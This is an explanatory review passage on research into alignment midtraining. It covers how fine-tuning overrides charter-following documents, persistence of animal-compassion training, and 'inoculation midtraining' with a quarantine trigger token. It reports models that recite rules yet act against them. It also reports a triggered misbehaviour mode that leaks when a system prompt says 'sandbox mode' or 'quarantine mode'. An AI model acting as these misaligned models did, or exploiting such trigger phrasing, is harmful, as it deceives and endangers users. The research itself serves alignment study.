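In the dispatch experiments by Baines and colleagues, with the AI clerk and the trading voyages, a small set of later examples conflicts directly with a large set of documents. Under the charter, which never mentions cost, a crew qualifies if its skill is at least the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any speciality the voyage needs. If several crews qualify, four tie-breakers choose between them, starting with the fewest voyages that year.

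In one example, a voyage needs three sailors for five days, has a difficulty of 4 and pays 700 coins. Only a crew called Kest has enough skill. Kest charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and a supplement of 65, for a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510. Kest is the right choice under both the charter and the profit motive, so the example is ambiguous.

Suppose Kest's daily rate rises to 35 coins. Sending Kest then costs 630 coins and leaves a profit of 70, while sending Uvara would leave 190. A clerk who follows the charter still sends Kest, but one who maximises profit sends Uvara. The test used conflicts like this one.

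Training had three stages:

- **Midtraining.** The model read memos, audit reports, textbook chapters and other documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed equally with general text. For the main experiments, the documents came to about 47.5 million tokens, repeated four times to make 190 million. Other models read about clerks who maximise profit, and comparison models read only general text.
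- **Instruction tuning.** Every model trained on about 100 million tokens of ordinary conversations.
- **Elicitation fine-tuning.** The model went twice through 8,192 dockets with the chosen crew as the answer. The researchers changed only a small set of added parameters, a common and cheap method called LoRA.

The fall from 90% to 13% described earlier was in GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model. Its comparison model followed the charter in 37% of conflicts when all the dockets were ambiguous and in 5% when 164 of them favoured profit, so the contrary examples shrank the documents' advantage from 53 percentage points to 8.

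The researchers also ran the experiment the other way round, with documents favouring profit and 164 examples favouring the charter. In the table, the gap is how much more often a model made the choice its documents favoured than the comparison model did:

| Model and documents | Gap, all examples ambiguous | Gap, 2% contrary | Later gap / earlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, charter | 53 points | 8 points | 0.15 |
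| GLM-4.5-Air, profit | 37 points | 37 points | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B, charter | 32 points | −5 points | −0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B, profit | 37 points | 6 points | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B, charter | 43 points | 1 point | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B, profit | 12 points | −2 points | −0.17 |

The last column is similar to the persistence ratio but not the same, because it compares two alternative kinds of fine-tuning rather than one model before and after. In five of the six rows, the contrary examples reversed the model's preference. The exception is the GLM model with profit documents, which still chose profit in 46% of conflicts and the charter in 38%. Baines and colleagues write that the contrary examples reverse the preference in either direction, but this model's preference did not quite reverse, and it kept the full advantage its documents had given it over the comparison model. Each result comes from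 a single training run, so it could be a fluke.

Training on about a billion tokens of charter documents, five times the usual amount, barely helped. When the charter conflicted with the contrary examples, GLM followed the charter 17% of the time, up from 13%.

The paper gives three different sizes for the contrary data, with 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in the appendix. The appendix also gives the length of each docket as 300 to 1,200 tokens, which implies a total of 49,000 to 197,000 for the 164 dockets, so 45,000 is slightly too low. But the model trained only on the assistant's answers, about 2% of the text, so the contrary signal was only 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Much of that was fixed wording around the name of a crew.

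### Rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated

A developer can't demonstrate every rule in fine-tuning, so it matters whether documents can cover the rest. Baines and colleagues left two clauses out of fine-tuning, the weekly limit and the tie-breaker on deferrals. In this experiment, every docket favoured the charter. The documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

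The clearest figures on the role of worked examples come from Gemma 3 12B. The researchers removed the examples from the documents for all seven clauses and kept the number of tokens the same. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the charter in 65% of conflicts with the usual documents, 37% with documents that contained only descriptions, and 22% with no charter documents. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on examples of clerks applying the rules.

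A separate experiment used an invented programming language called Python 4. Its documents covered eight rules of interest. For example, every line ends in two semicolons, and the logical operators are in capitals. Fine-tuning demonstrated four of the rules and neither showed nor contradicted the other four. These are the rates at which GLM-4.5-Air used the four missing rules when a problem called for them:

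| Python 4 documents | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 40 million tokens | 40.6% | 27.7% | 10.5% |
| 200 million tokens | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

The model became less likely to follow rules that nothing in the fine-tuning opposed. The persistence ratio after 1,024 examples is about 0.26 with the smaller set of documents and 0.67 with the larger one, so using more documents helped considerably here. Results varied widely between rules. Use of capitalised operators fell from 65% to 22% with the larger set, while use of underscores in large numbers rose slightly.

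### Reinforcement learning, and models that recite the charter

Baines and colleagues also trained Gemma 4 26B with reinforcement learning on ambiguous dockets, where either motive earns the same reward. They took the change that training on charter documents had made to the pretrained model's parameters and added it to the finished public assistant, a shortcut they call grafting.

After supervised fine-tuning, the charter documents gave this model a clear advantage, reported as 34 points in the paper's text but as 40% against 20% in its full results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew. The comparison model also had less midtraining (50 million tokens instead of 190 million), so the charter may not account for all 8 points.

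When the model reasoned in writing, the documents gave a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them. It may have learned to pick the cheapest crew because adding up prices is easier than applying seven clauses in order, so that habit earned reward more reliably early on.

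The GLM model with 2% contrary examples, which still endorsed the charter in conversation, showed a similar split between knowledge and action. It did about as well as the charter-following model on a multiple-choice quiz and was about as likely to prefer fairness to profit in questions about ordinary businesses. It also listed the criteria when asked how to pick a crew. Telling a charter-trained Gemma 3 27B to follow the charter made no significant difference, but putting the charter's full text in the prompt helped, so the model could apply the rules when the prompt included them.

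### Whether this refutes elasticity

That 164 examples overturned 190 million tokens of charter documents is consistent with elasticity, although it first appears to contradict it. The theory predicts that the smaller dataset loses its influence, and the charter documents were tiny next to the pretraining corpus. The untreated models mostly leaned towards profit, so the charter models' collapse could even be a rebound to that default.

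The experiments in the other direction make elasticity a less convincing explanation. After training on 164 examples favouring the charter, the untreated Gemma 3 12B followed it in 65% of conflicts, up from 22%. These examples moved the model away from its default about as easily as others moved it back. If elasticity were the main cause, we would expect one direction to be easier than the other.

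The theorem describes what happens when a model is disturbed again, so a direct test would need a fourth training stage. Researchers could take the Gemma model that learned to follow the charter from 164 examples, train it on unrelated text, and see whether it went back to favoring profit. Baines and colleagues tested their models straight after training on the dockets, so their results don't refute elasticity. They do show that the amount of text is a poor guide to which influence prevails.

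Relevance and recency seem to matter more. The contrary dockets had the same layout and form of answer as the test, and they came in the last stage. Tice and colleagues also found that a tenth as much text worked nearly as well at the end of training, which fits this. The stage with the dockets also used ten times the learning rate of midtraining, although LoRA normally needs a higher rate. Putting the same 164 dockets into midtraining would help show how much their timing mattered.

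The other 98% of the examples also matter. Baines and colleagues repeated an experiment on model spec midtraining, in which a model reads documents explaining its developer's rules and then trains on about 10,000 answers that follow them. The ordinary answers supported the documents, whereas most dockets were neutral. The researchers tested the models in scenarios where an AI agent could cause harm. With 2% contrary answers, the misalignment score of Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 0.06 to 0.31 with the documents and from 0.44 to 0.65 without them. The advantage of the model with documents shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34, so nearly 90% of the documents' effect remained, although the researchers fairly stress how much that model deteriorated.

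That result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the dispatch task. Unlike honesty or avoiding harm, shipping rules from an invented world have almost no support elsewhere in a model's training. The post-training was also light, using about a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3's and, in the main experiments, no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained most models only once. They expect that leading companies have better methods for writing documents. A company would also have many more chances both to introduce problems and to notice and correct them.

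### Compassion for animals

Fine-tuning can weaken the documents' effect even when it doesn't contradict them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study concern for animals because ordinary post-training hardly addresses it. They used a language model to write roughly 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, which cited trusted institutions and claimed that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these documents and another on questions and answers with a similar message.

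Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, research and city planning. Another model judges whether each answer considers animals' interests, offers less harmful alternatives, avoids false certainty and so on. After the first stage, the researchers trained both models on ordinary instruction data that had nothing to do with animals:

| Ordinary instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
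|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage fell from 36 points to 6 and then to almost nothing. But both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, so the gap narrowed at the end because the other model's score rose faster. Testing an untreated model at every stage would show how much concern for animals each model had gained and kept. The comparison was also uneven, because the document model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other on only 0.19 million.

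Perhaps the later training undid the effect because it wasn't entirely unrelated to animal welfare. Ordinary instruction data presumably contains many answers about food or farming that don't mention animal welfare, and leaving it out lowers the score on this test. The model may have kept some concern for animals but learned to raise it less often.

The kind of later training mattered. In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning from an AI judge of general helpfulness did not. Hu, Wright and colleagues had also found that more of their documents' effects survived reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. The documents' effects lasted less well in the dispatch models, probably because reinforcement learning trained those models on the same choice the documents were about.

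Brazilek and Tidmarsh found one effect that did last. Models trained on the animal documents were more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, and the difference was still statistically significant after supervised fine-tuning. The documents never mentioned human welfare. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the test had only 15 questions and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

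They note that Tice and colleagues found much greater persistence, and suggest that the order of training may be responsible, since they added their own documents to a model that was already an assistant. The amount of text may also explain the difference, as Tice and colleagues used at least a hundred times as much.

### Documents that change what later training teaches

A developer could use documents to change how the model interprets bad data, instead of hoping that the documents' effect survives it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with a token that wasn't in the model's vocabulary. Their documents described AI systems that behave well except in a quarantine mode, marked by the new token, where they behave badly so that researchers can study the results.

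The researchers trained Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter base model, on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. They then taught it to hold conversations, and finally fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. Some versions gave the advice in German or Shakespearean English. The researchers hoped the model would keep the harmless style everywhere but show the bad conduct only in quarantine mode.

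This partly worked. Without the token in the prompt, the model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same fine-tuning prompts but no documents. On tests of wider misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. Some of the writing styles carried over to ordinary conversation more than others.

A persistence ratio would miss this effect. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the model with documents showed almost no misconduct under any prompt tested, so there was little or no gap to preserve. The documents made a difference only once the model was trained on harmful data, much as the early music data reduced later forgetting. The aligned documents used by Tice and colleagues gave no consistent protection against similar bad advice, but nothing in the fine-tuning in that study indicated that the advice was a special case.

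The content of the documents explains only part of the benefit. When the researchers wrote documents in which quarantine mode made an AI system relate everything to baking, misconduct also fell, though usually by less. Having a separate context to attach the bad advice to seems to help by itself.

More documents did not always help. Ten million tokens had little effect. The best result came at 300 million, and the rate of bad advice then rose from 26% to 38% at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn the described misconduct more easily than the condition attached to it, so a very large number of documents might begin to teach the misconduct itself. The settings that worked at 120 billion parameters did not work consistently at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

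Reinforcement learning gave stronger results when the researchers rewarded the model only for dangerous advice. Models without protection became misaligned almost everywhere, while those trained on documents covering several kinds of misconduct showed almost no misalignment outside quarantine in every run. When the reward also depended on following precise formatting instructions, the separation between behavior inside and outside quarantine weakened. Adding such instructions to an ordinary question brought back some of the misconduct, because the model had come to associate it with that format.

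Inoculation prompting did at least as well in most of these tests and takes far fewer resources. It uses no special documents, only a prompt during the harmful fine-tuning that describes the model as an assistant that deliberately gives dangerous advice. It reduced bad advice more than the documents did, and reduced wider misconduct about as much. Jose and Stastny likewise found that a message in the prompt prevented wider misalignment where documents with the same message had failed.

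The quarantine also leaked. After the harmful fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the new token with ordinary words in the prompt:

| System prompt | Bad advice | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Anyone who can edit the system prompt could therefore bring out much of the behaviour the token was supposed to contain, without knowing the token exists.
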